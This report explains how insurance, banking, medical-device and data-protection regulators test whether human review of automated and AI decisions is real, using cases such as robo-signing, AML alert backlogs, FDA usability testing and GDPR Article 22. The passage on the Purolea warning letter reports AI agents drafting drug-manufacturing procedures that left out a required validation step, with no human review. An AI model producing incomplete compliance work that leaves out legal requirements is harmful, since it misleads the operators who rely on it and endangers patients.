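Insurance regulators face the same problem. Since March 2026, twelve states have been trying out a set of AI questions on insurers: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some states asked the questions during examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. A draft from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2026) covers AI that directly affects consumers. It requires an insurer to discuss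 whether there is a human in the loop, whether the volume of transactions is high, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. If an insurer reports human review of every claim, a high volume of claims and half as many claims handlers as last year, the regulator has good reason to check on site whether the reviews take place.

At a meeting of the regulators in August, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, said that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He had heard this mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is a good minimum, and a company that can't find a single example has a serious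 problem. But one example could be the only one in three years, so a regulator would do better to choose the month and ask for every example in it.

### Sworn statements that nobody checked

The best-known failure of human review in American banking, called robo-signing, did not involve AI. In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and it usually supports its case with a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The signer swears to have personal knowledge of the facts or to have checked the records. During the foreclosure crisis that followed 2007, large mortgage companies had employees sign these statements in bulk without checking anything.

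Borrowers' lawyers exposed robo-signing by questioning the people who signed the foreclosure documents. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed around 10,000 documents a month, which is about one for every minute of the working day. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other companies soon suspended foreclosures.

The examiners came afterwards. John Walsh, then acting head of the OCC, told Congress late that year that neither the banks' internal audits and quality checks nor the complaints reaching his agency had pointed to a systemic problem with foreclosure documents. These were reasonable sources to consult, but none of them involved asking the people who signed the documents how they spent their workday.

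Federal supervisors then examined fourteen mortgage companies and went through about 2,800 foreclosure files. They confirmed that signers often hadn't checked the documents. They also found that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, although a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the law on military service protected the borrower or the borrower had just been approved for a trial change to the loan. A real review was supposed to catch these cases. In most cases, though, checking the statement would not have changed the result, so an examiner who tested only whether the foreclosures were justified would have found little wrong.

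On 13 April 2011 the supervisors issued public orders against all fourteen companies. The OCC found that the banks had filed sworn statements claiming personal knowledge or a review of the records when, in many cases, there had been neither. It also criticised their staffing, internal audit and supervision of outside law firms. Banks had to make sure that signers had done what they swore to. They also had to measure whether they had enough staff, for example by setting limits on how many loans each employee handled. The staffing requirement was probably more useful, because nobody can check a file properly in a minute, whatever the bank's policy.

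The orders also required independent consultants to re-examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and find borrowers who had suffered financial harm. This work was slow and expensive, and in January 2013 the supervisors ended it for ten of the companies, which agreed instead to provide $8.5 billion in payments and other help. Many borrowers therefore received money without anyone determining whether a careful reviewer would have saved their home.

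### Alerts closed without investigation

Banks also rely on people to review the output of software that looks for money laundering. The software flags a transaction, and an analyst looks into it and either closes the alert or passes it on. If the bank concludes that the activity is suspicious, it must report the activity to the government. Most alerts are false alarms, so an analyst who closes every alert will usually be right.

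Rabobank's Californian subsidiary went further and made this a rule. It kept a "Verified List" of customers whose activity it had already reviewed, and told staff that no one on the list needed further review, even if their transactions later changed dramatically. Hundreds of millions of dollars in untraceable cash, some of it from Mexico, passed through the bank's rural branches near the border. The analysts who closed these alerts were following instructions, so they would have passed a test of whether staff complied with policy. An examiner could have found the flaw in the policy's design by reading the instructions for closing an alert and checking what an analyst had to look at before doing so.

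The OCC found deficiencies in an examination that began in 2012, and executives responded with false and misleading information about the bank's controls. A public order to repair the programme followed in December 2013. In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the examination and agreed to forfeit about $369 million, and the OCC fined it another $50 million. A bank that lies to an examiner about human review can therefore lose far more money than it would by admitting that the review is poor.

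Simple ratios, such as investigations to alerts, can expose the same fault elsewhere. Banamex USA, a subsidiary of Citigroup, admitted in 2017 that it had opened fewer than ten investigations from more than 18,000 alerts about money transfers. The usual remedy is a look-back, in which the bank reviews old transactions again and files the reports it missed. A look-back is expensive, but it directly measures what the original arrangement failed to catch. U.S. Bank, which had capped its alerts at a number its staff could handle, generated about 24,000 more alerts and filed more than 2,000 more reports when it went back over a period of past transactions.

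### From a private demand to a public order

Most findings never get as far as these did. An examiner who finds a serious weakness first issues a matter requiring attention, and the bank promises to correct the weakness by a set date. If the bank doesn't, the supervisor can ask its directors to sign an informal agreement, and can then impose a formal order, enforceable in court and with fines. But federal law requires an order if a bank lacks an adequate anti-money-laundering compliance programme or fails to fix a problem with the programme that its supervisor has already reported.

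Federal law also requires supervisors to publish their final orders, with narrow exceptions. Anything short of a final order normally stays confidential, and the bank itself may not disclose it. Supervisors argue that bankers speak more openly in private and that a published criticism could start a run on a bank that was only slightly at fault. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a bank's human review has passed a test, failed one or never been tested.

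Confidential findings can also pile up without much effect. A 2012 Senate investigation of HSBC's American bank reported that OCC examiners had identified at least 83 anti-money-laundering matters requiring attention over about five years before the OCC issued a public order in October 2010. By then the bank had a backlog of more than 17,000 unreviewed alerts. The examiners' superiors had been slow to escalate the findings.

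### The dispute over limits on criticism

Supervisors have since made even the first step harder for examiners, mainly through the OCC's November rule, which limits matters requiring attention to cases involving violations of law or material financial harm.

When the OCC and FDIC proposed the rule in October 2025, they argued that examiners should prioritize material financial risks over policies, processes and documentation. This argument has some merit for human review, because a bank that expects criticism for every missing signature will make sure it has signatures, and may get them the way the mortgage companies did. Supporters can also point to Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 despite having 31 open supervisory findings.

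Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same bank, arguing that its supervisors waited too long to act on what they had found. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on the agencies to scrap their recent limits on examiners' criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks that AI worsens.

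For human review, the critics have the stronger argument in at least one kind of case, where the harm is large but arrives late. In 2007, the borrowers in robo-signed files really were behind on their payments, and no court had complained. An examiner who discovered the practice then would have struggled to show that it could reasonably be expected to cause the bank material financial harm, although it eventually cost the industry billions. She might have cited the false oaths as a violation of law, if they fell under one of the laws the rule covers. The examiner at the car-loan bank might have no violation to cite, because banking law does not generally require a loan officer to read borderline applications.

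## How medical device regulators check human oversight

The FDA can rarely watch a clinician decide a case, as a bank examiner can with a loan officer, because it inspects the company that makes the device and the clinician works for someone else. It therefore does much of its checking before a device goes on sale, when it can ask the maker to show that the intended users can supervise it.

For example, the maker of software that marks suspected nodules (small growths that are occasionally cancer) on chest CT scans might say that a radiologist reviews every scan and makes the diagnosis. This review protects patients only if the radiologist searches the areas the software left unmarked, dismisses its marks on harmless tissue, and notices when the software has failed to process part of a scan.

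### Testing users before sale

The maker starts with a use-related risk analysis, a table of the tasks a user performs, the mistakes they could make, the harm that could follow and what the maker has done about it. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could seriously harm someone. Searching the unmarked areas of an image would be a critical task, since a radiologist who skips it could miss a cancer. The FDA's main guidance on the subject, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), treats the severity of the harm as a better guide than its probability, because nobody can estimate well how often people will make a given mistake, and many mistakes are discovered only by watching people use the device.

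The FDA prefers makers to remove a danger by changing the design. Its second choice is a protective measure such as an alarm, and its last is a warning or training. For example, the nodule software could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded her own findings, it could alert her when part of a scan is missing, or its manual could tell her to examine the whole scan every time. The manual instruction costs almost nothing, but it works only if she remembers to follow it. A company whose human oversight consists of an instruction to review everything is relying on the kind of safeguard the FDA ranks last.

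The maker then watches people use the finished product, in a test called human factors validation. The participants should resemble the real users, so the maker's own employees don't normally count. They should work in realistic conditions, including interruptions if real users would face them. They should get the same training as customers, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget what they learned. Observers record what the participants do, including close calls, in which someone makes a mistake and corrects it in time. A radiologist who doesn't notice that a third of the scan is missing has failed the task, even if they say the software was easy to use.

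The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Suppose 10% of radiologists would overlook the missing part of the scan. Each participant then has a 0.9 chance of noticing it, and the chance that all 15 notice is 0.9^15, or about 21%. The test therefore reveals the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^15, about 79%. Rarer mistakes are much harder to find:

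| Share of users who make the mistake | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test in which no participant makes a particular mistake also doesn't rule out that the mistake is common. If 18% of users would make it, all 15 participants in a test would still avoid it about one time in twenty.

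The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 experiment rather than on this formula, which assumes that the chance of a user running into each problem is fixed and known. Real users differ in skill and experience. If the people who overlook missing images are mostly junior doctors on night shifts, a test of 15 senior radiologists may never reveal the problem. In the experiment, Faulkner tested 60 people on a piece of software. Samples of 15 from this group found 97% of the known problems on average, and never less than 90%.

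The agency also says the test is meant to find design flaws, not to measure how often people make mistakes. This works well for a badly placed button, because the maker can move it and test again if three participants press the wrong one. It works less well for lapses of attention, because a participant on her first afternoon with the software has had no time to become complacent, whereas a radiologist may stop searching the unmarked areas only after six months in which the software was nearly always right.

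Some users also skip a step deliberately. The FDA gives the example of people who test their own blood sugar without disinfecting the finger first, although they have read the warning and know the risk. One reason they give is "that's just not how I do it". The agency considers the remaining risk acceptable because further redesign probably wouldn't change the habit and the meter does more good than harm. By the same reasoning, the FDA could accept software whose users knowingly skip part of their review.

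Only some makers have to send the FDA a test like this. Since 1 August 2026, the agency has sorted applications into three categories. Its staff explained them at a town hall meeting, published as *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A maker that replaces the plain screen for programming an implanted drug pump with a colour touchscreen should submit a full validation study, because doctors have made mistakes with such pumps before. A maker that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gut lesions, without changing the screen, need only submit a short justification and a summary.

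The second example is questionable as a test of human oversight. Suppose the old algorithm missed one lesion in ten and the new one misses one in fifty. The doctor sees the same screen, but the errors she is supposed to catch are rarer and perhaps of a different kind, and she has less reason to keep looking for them. The new version may well be better for patients, but a study of doctors using the old version provides little evidence about whether they would catch the new version's mistakes.

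FDA staff stressed that the categories affect only what a maker submits, not how much testing it should do. The agency also recommends that makers keep their human factors records whether or not they submit them, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*. An investigator at the factory may therefore be able to read records that FDA reviewers never received.

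### Clinicians with and without the AI

For software that helps doctors read images, the FDA often also wants a different kind of study. A group of clinicians reads the same cases with and without the software, usually some weeks apart so that they don't remember them. Researchers then compare both sets of answers with the correct diagnoses. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, a program that marks wrist fractures on X-rays, after its maker had 24 clinicians read 200 cases this way. They found about 80% of the fractures with the program and about 75% without it.

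This is good evidence that the program helps, but it doesn't show that clinicians supervise it, because a clinician who copied every answer from a more accurate program would also improve.

A good average can hide poor oversight. Suppose that 100 chest scans each contain one nodule, and the software finds 90 of them. A radiologist working alone finds 80, including 6 of the 10 that the software misses. With the software switched on, she accepts all 90 of its marks but finds only 2 of the 10 it misses. The study is a success because her total rises from 80 to 92, even though she now catches fewer of the software's misses.

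A regulator could see how much the doctor contributes by asking for separate results on the cases the software got wrong. Those cases are few, so the study would need to include more of them than a random sample would. Without separate results, the FDA learns that the doctor does better with the software than alone, which is what matters most to the patient, but it can't tell how much the doctor contributed to the combined result.

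### Software that escapes the device rules

For some products the FDA makes no such check, because the clinician's review is itself one of the reasons the product is not a medical device. Congress created this exclusion in 2016 for certain clinical decision support software, meaning programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients. The agency gives its current interpretation in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Software escapes the device rules if it meets four criteria, set out in a transcript of the later version, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026):

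- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a sensor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It is meant to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

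The nodule software fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how carefully radiologists check its results. A program that matches a patient's kidney disease to published guidelines and lists the recommended treatments can meet all four criteria.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what their software is for, which data it uses, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out anything relevant about the particular patient, such as a missing test result. The FDA warns against overloading doctors with detail, since they have little time to read between appointments.

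The FDA takes automation bias seriously. It reasons that people rely more heavily on a machine when they are in a hurry, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. A program that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, as is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may not be regulated as a device. But the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision becomes "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

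The 2026 guidance is more permissive in one respect. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees a single recommendation can accept it without having to choose between options. The January changes allow more products to reach the market without the agency's review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026).

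The FDA does not routinely verify that clinicians review the basis of a recommendation. The developer initially decides whether its product qualifies, and the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not how doctors use it. The agency says that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". If a clinic's doctors accepted every suggestion from a qualifying program within four seconds, the program would probably still not be a device. Its maker would not have a device maker's duty to report injuries to the FDA, and the agency would not conduct device inspections that could reveal the problem.

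A claim of human oversight can take a product out of medical device supervision altogether, whereas at a bank it can put a system in a lower risk tier.

A reasonable defence of the exclusion is that doctors have always used textbooks, risk scores and colleagues' advice without FDA approval, and they answer to licensing boards and the courts for their decisions. This is convincing for the kidney program, because a doctor can open the guideline and see whether her patient fits it. It is much less convincing for a statistical model that weighs two hundred entries in the patient's record. The doctor can read how the developer trained the model, but she can't work through the calculation for her patient, so her "independent review" may amount to deciding whether the answer looks plausible.

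### Inside a factory inspection

New quality rules for device makers, based largely on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect on 2 February 2026. The FDA dropped its old inspection method the same day, as it announced in *Medical Device Inspections to Be Conducted Under an Updated Process*. Its investigators now follow *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), a manual that organises each inspection around the risks to patients and users.

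How much FDA investigators examine depends on the company's history. At a company's first inspection, they have to cover a long list of topics, including how it validated its designs, how it handles complaints and whether it corrects its mistakes. They also cover internal audits and management reviews, which the old rules generally let companies withhold. At later routine inspections, they need to examine only one topic in each of six areas. This shorter inspection is also the norm when the FDA visits because of a specific concern, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA updates compliance program inspection manual for the QMSR age*. An investigator could therefore meet the minimum for the design area without reading the study of how people use the product.

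Suppose an investigator visits the maker of the nodule software. Before the visit, she reads the injury reports and recall records that the FDA has on file. When she arrives, she asks for the company's risk records and picks one entry, "radiologist overlooks a nodule that the software did not mark".

She traces this entry to the design file, which should contain the safeguard the company chose and its evidence that the safeguard works. If the safeguard is a sentence in the manual, she can ask whether anyone tested it, and on whom. The company may have a validation study with 15 radiologists, but the study is no evidence about this entry if the software was right on every scan they read.

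The complaints show what happened after the sale. Suppose hospitals have complained 40 times about missed nodules, and the company closed 31 of the complaints as "user error", citing the manual's instruction to examine the whole scan. One such complaint may be about a careless radiologist, but if all 31 came from different hospitals, the product probably makes the mistake easy. The investigator can check whether the company looked for a common cause and whether it should have reported any of the cases to the FDA.

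Finally, she looks at the corrective action. If the company emailed customers a reminder to review every scan, she can ask how it knows the email worked. Similarly, before a device goes on sale, the FDA won't accept a promise of extra training as the answer to a failed test unless the maker has data showing that the training helps.

But the FDA tells its investigators to limit their observations on a Form 483 to the company's procedures and whether it followed them, and not to comment on whether a design is adequate, safe or effective. She could record that the company failed to investigate repeated complaints, but not that no radiologist with eighty scans to read could be expected to catch these errors, although that may be the more important finding. For the highest-risk devices, the manual directs investigators to take doubts about a design to the FDA's product reviewers and document them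 in the inspection report. This makes sense because a reviewer has clinical experts to consult and an investigator on a three-day visit may not, but it means the investigator who read the complaints can't formally tell the company what they imply about human review.

The company should reply within 15 business days of the inspection's end. The FDA then classifies the inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated or official action indicated. The last can lead to a warning letter, which the agency calls its principal means of notifying companies of violations.

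### A warning letter about unreviewed AI documents

The clearest case so far of the FDA penalising a company for not reviewing AI output comes from drug manufacturing, which has quality rules similar to those for devices. From 28 to 30 October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including some sold for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes what they found.

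Much of the letter concerns problems unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and relied on its suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit, the staff responsible for approving or rejecting drugs, had not made sure anyone reviewed the production records before a batch went out. The FDA also said the shingles and herpes products were unapproved new drugs.

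The company told the investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make a drug. The rules require the quality unit to approve or reject such documents. The FDA found that the company had failed to review them for accuracy and compliance, and cited this as a separate violation.

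A drug maker must show that its process reliably produces what it is supposed to before it distributes the product, and Purolea had not done so. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known of the requirement because, in the FDA's paraphrase, the AI agent "never told you it was required". A competent reviewer would have noticed that the drug-making procedures left out a basic legal requirement, so the omission was the most telling evidence that no one had reviewed them competently.

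Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the letter. The FDA told it to explain what would happen to products still on the market, and recommended hiring a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation if it wanted to resume production. If Purolea used AI for this work in future, an authorised person from its quality unit would have to review and clear every output.

This was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI and the first to discuss its use in quality systems in detail, according to the compliance consultant Asa Waldstein in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). A lawyer told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the letter doesn't mean the FDA opposes AI.

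The case was also easy because the company volunteered that it used AI and, when asked about the missing requirement, practically conceded that nobody had checked. A better-organised company could have had a manager sign every page without reading it, which would satisfy the FDA's remedy on paper. Waldstein suggests a harder test, that staff should be able to defend what a document says and why. An investigator could choose one specification and ask the person who signed it where the limit came from, a question that someone who had only signed it would struggle to answer.

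### From the maker to the hospital

The people who should have reviewed Purolea's documents worked for a company that the FDA regulates. A radiologist who uses the nodule software doesn't work for such a company, so the agency can't limit how many scans she reads in a day. Her workload may affect her oversight more than anything on the screen does.

Incident reports cover part of this gap. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, and must tell the maker about serious injuries. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, along with malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. This works fairly well for a drug pump that delivers ten times the intended dose, because the error is obvious within the hour.

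Incident reporting is poorly suited to detecting failures of human review. If the software and the radiologist both miss a nodule, the patient goes home with a clean result, and the cancer may be found eighteen months later at a different hospital. To file a report, someone would have to retrieve the old scan, see that the nodule was visible, and suspect that the software had influenced the radiologist. It is easier to conclude that the radiologist made a mistake. The reports also can't show how often review succeeds, because when a radiologist catches the software's error, nobody is hurt and there is usually nothing to report.

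Hospital accreditors examine patient care more directly. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, sends surveyors without notice, usually about every three years. They trace selected patients' care across departments and talk to the staff who treated them. A surveyor could ask a radiologist to show how she handled a scan on which the software found nothing. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance asking hospitals to monitor the quality of their AI tools and train the people who use them, but the guidance is voluntary. A hospital can keep its accreditation without measuring whether its doctors catch the software's errors.

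Studies after a product goes on sale could supply the missing numbers. The FDA can make one a condition of approval for a high-risk device, and can order one for some other devices, but it doesn't do this for every AI product. Some of the best evidence has come from hospitals that checked the products themselves. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported on a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a medical records software company. They compared the model's past scores with what had happened to the hospital's patients. The model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, while generating alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

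A hospital could study its reviewers in the same way. It has the software's output, the radiologists' reports and, eventually, the patients' diagnoses, so it could count how often radiologists corrected the software and how often they should have. Federal rules generally don't require this, and the results might include evidence that patients could use against the hospital in court.

### How Europe audits device makers

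European regulators also concentrate on the maker, but delegate most of the work. A company that wants to sell all but the lowest-risk devices in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated. The notified body examines the company's quality system and technical files before it issues the certificate. Afterwards it has to audit the company at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making these audits less frequent.

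The unannounced visits are largely a response to a fraud. For years the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. The auditors gave notice before they came, and staff cleared away the evidence. By the time French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the company's implants.

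The FDA inspects less regularly than European auditors do, because it schedules inspections by risk. It normally gives several days' notice of a routine visit. It also accepts audits by outside organisations in place of its own routine inspections, under a programme it runs with regulators in other countries, which makes its system more like the European one. European auditors visit each maker more often. But the maker chooses and pays its notified body, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient that an FDA investigator does not have.

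Unannounced audits are less useful for checking human review of AI than they were for checking silicone. On these visits, the auditor has to test a sample of what the company makes. For the nodule software, this could mean confirming that customers receive the same version that the notified body assessed. But the radiologists don't work at the company's site. A comparable test of their work would be an unannounced visit to a hospital's reading room at the end of a night shift, which is not part of a notified body's job. The EU's AI Act is due to add oversight duties for organisations that use high-risk AI.

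European law requires device makers to keep monitoring their devices after sale. They must plan how to collect clinical data on a device in use, or justify not doing so, and for all but the lower-risk devices they must report regularly on what they learn. In the United States, the FDA imposes studies of this kind case by case. The European requirement could reveal a great deal about human review, depending on how a maker meets it. The nodule company could compare old scans with later diagnoses and count the cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed. A survey asking customers whether they review every scan would reveal less, because they would presumably say yes.

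## How data protection authorities judge human intervention

Data protection authorities can examine the organisation that uses a system on people, whereas device regulators mostly examine the company that makes it. In the European Union, data protection authorities also have a specific legal reason to ask whether anyone reviewed a decision, because under Article 22 of the GDPR the answer can determine whether the organisation was allowed to make the decision that way.

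### Why a reviewer changes the legal position

Suppose Daan Visser, a self-employed plumber, applies online to a Dutch lender for €20,000 to buy a van. The lender's software scores him at 41 out of 100 and recommends refusal because his income fell by a third last year. He had spent four months recovering from a broken leg and has since gone back to full-time work, but the form had no box where he could explain this.

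If a lender's software sends a credit refusal without anyone looking at it, the lender has made a decision "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, which applies even if the person never objects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

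The GDPR's ban on making significant decisions solely by automated means has three exceptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must also let the applicant ask for a human to review the case, give their side and contest the result.

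If a credit officer takes a meaningful part in the decision before it takes effect, Article 22 doesn't apply and the lender needs no exception, though it must still follow the rest of the GDPR. This gives lenders an incentive to have an officer sign off on decisions without much review. If a lender refuses 1,000 applications a month, reviewing them takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each, but less than six hours at 20 seconds each. In both cases the lender can tell the authority that a person decides every application.

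Under the joint guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised the same test in 2019, writing that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. A supervisor can learn little from one well-documented file about whether a reviewer does this routinely.

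### When the score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of 7 December 2023 made it harder to rely on a reviewer at the end of the process. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ went to court.

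The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender's step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

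If Visser's lender buys its scores from an agency and refuses nearly everyone who scores below 50, the agency may be making the decision, even though a credit officer clicks the button. An authority would want to know how often applicants with poor scores still get a loan, and why.

The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". An officer who refuses 97% of low-scoring applicants may have studied every file and found that most of them can't afford the loan. Such a high refusal rate is a good reason to open an inquiry, but the authority still has to find out how the officer made the decisions.

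### The Dutch authority's questions

The Dutch authority published draft guidance on human intervention in March 2025 and the final version in July, announced in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Several organisations that commented on the draft asked about its legal status, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The guidance is advice, and in the draft the authority warns against treating it as a checklist. But a lender would be unwise to ignore it, because about two weeks after publication the authority cited it in a letter telling the Dutch tax office what to fix.

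Both versions have four headings: human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft's questions about human factors cover what reviewers know and what they may take into account. They include whether reviewers have or can get information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can correct its data, and whether they could make the decision without the algorithm.

Visser's lender would probably fail if it answered that its officer sees the same form as the software and can't contact applicants. The officer would never learn about the broken leg, so she could only repeat the software's reasoning. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no room to judge whether other facts matter.

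The officer also needs a general understanding of how the software reaches its scores. If one person can't master both the subject and the system, the authority suggests a team that includes someone who can evaluate the algorithm. The authority doesn't assume that more human judgement always helps. People have biases, and they find it hard to defend a judgement based on experience against a precise number.

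Technology and design covers what the officer sees and in what order. The authority asks whether anything on the screen could affect a reviewer's neutrality, and whether the screen shows what its numbers mean. Suppose Visser's file opens with a red "41: high risk", gives no reasons, and offers only "approve" and "refuse". This design does poorly on both questions, because people tend to cling to the first thing they see, and the officer can't tell from a bare score what to check. She also can't offer him a smaller loan, which she might have done before the lender bought the software.

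The lender could have its reviewer record her own view before she sees the score, much as the nodule software could hide its marks until the radiologist has finished. It could also give her some applications with no score, or mix randomly chosen cases with those the software has flagged, so that she can't assume every file is suspect. The authority also suggests varying how the software presents its output, but warns that this might change the decisions themselves. The lender would have to make sure that similar applicants don't get different decisions because the software's output was presented differently.

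The authority's questions about process cover how long reviewers usually have for a case, whether they must complete a minimum number each day, and what happens to them when they disagree with the algorithm. It doesn't set a minimum time, because the time needed depends on the decision. The lender might say that its officer handles 40 files an hour and can override the software if she explains why to her manager. She would then have an average of 90 seconds for a file like Visser's, and disagreeing with the software would take more effort than agreeing.

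Training can also leave staff unable or unwilling to use their power to override a system. The authority gives the example of a manager who can see that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the system. In the Polish employment service, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned advisers not to correct its results, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. An investigator who read only the written policy would miss this, so it is worth getting the training slides and talking to someone who attended.

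The governance questions for managers cover whether the organisation wrote down its policy on human intervention, whether reviewers helped draft it, whether the organisation tested the system with them before launch, and whether it checks if the intervention is meaningful. A lender's answer would be weak if it could only produce a form on which each officer accepts responsibility for her decisions. The authority says responsibility shouldn't rest with the reviewer alone, since she could be blamed for a system that other people designed badly. Oregon's advice that a reviewer should be ready to say "it's on me" is therefore incomplete unless whoever set her workload also accepts responsibility.

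The authority suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's output, tracking complaints, and introducing misleading results to see whether reviewers notice. It also recognises that monitoring can make reviewers more reluctant to challenge the algorithm, particularly if they think the organisation is watching for disagreement.

### How an investigation works

Complaints are a poor way to discover rubber-stamping. A loan applicant who is told that the lender "carefully assessed" his application can ask whether the decision was automated, but if the lender replies that an officer made it, he can't see what the officer did. An authority that starts its own inquiry doesn't need an applicant to suspect anything, and it can ask about many systems at once.

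In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax office for information about software that selects tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The authority's *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) shows that the tax office was using more than 100 of these tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. The tax office reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and it didn't know whether there was any for a small number.

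The authority did not accept the three-quarters figure as sufficient. It told the tax office to find out whether the intervention was meaningful, that is, whether a person's assessment determined the consequences instead of the computer's. It also warned that selection could harm people before any reviewer saw their case, for example if the tax office automatically shared a list of "risky" taxpayers with other agencies. Carefully checking the tax return afterwards would not undo that harm.

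Investigators can test a more detailed claim if the organisation has written a data protection impact assessment. Organisations generally have to write one, setting out the risks and safeguards, before they use automated decisions with significant effects. It should record how far people take part in the decision and at what stage. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the government that it should cover compliance with Article 22. If the lender states in its assessment that an officer reads the applicant's bank statements before every refusal, an investigator can check whether the officer's software lets her open them. But the tax office had carried out such an assessment for fewer than 10% of its tools.

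An authority that visits an organisation can also demand access to its equipment and the personal data it holds. At the lender, an investigator could ask the officer to open Visser's file and show what was on her screen when she refused him. The Dutch authority recommends that organisations go through the process with their reviewers in a similar way, several times if possible, to estimate how long a decision takes. If the estimate were twelve minutes, a lender whose officers handle 40 files an hour, or one every 90 seconds, would have difficulty showing that they review each file properly.

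The organisation carries much of the burden of proof, because the GDPR requires it to comply and to be able to demonstrate that it does. The authority applied this principle strictly to the tax office's choice of selection criteria and would not accept an unrecorded justification. A lender with no record of its reviews can't simply challenge the authority to prove that they didn't happen. An authority must still establish a violation before it can impose a fine, and the lender can contest its evidence in court.

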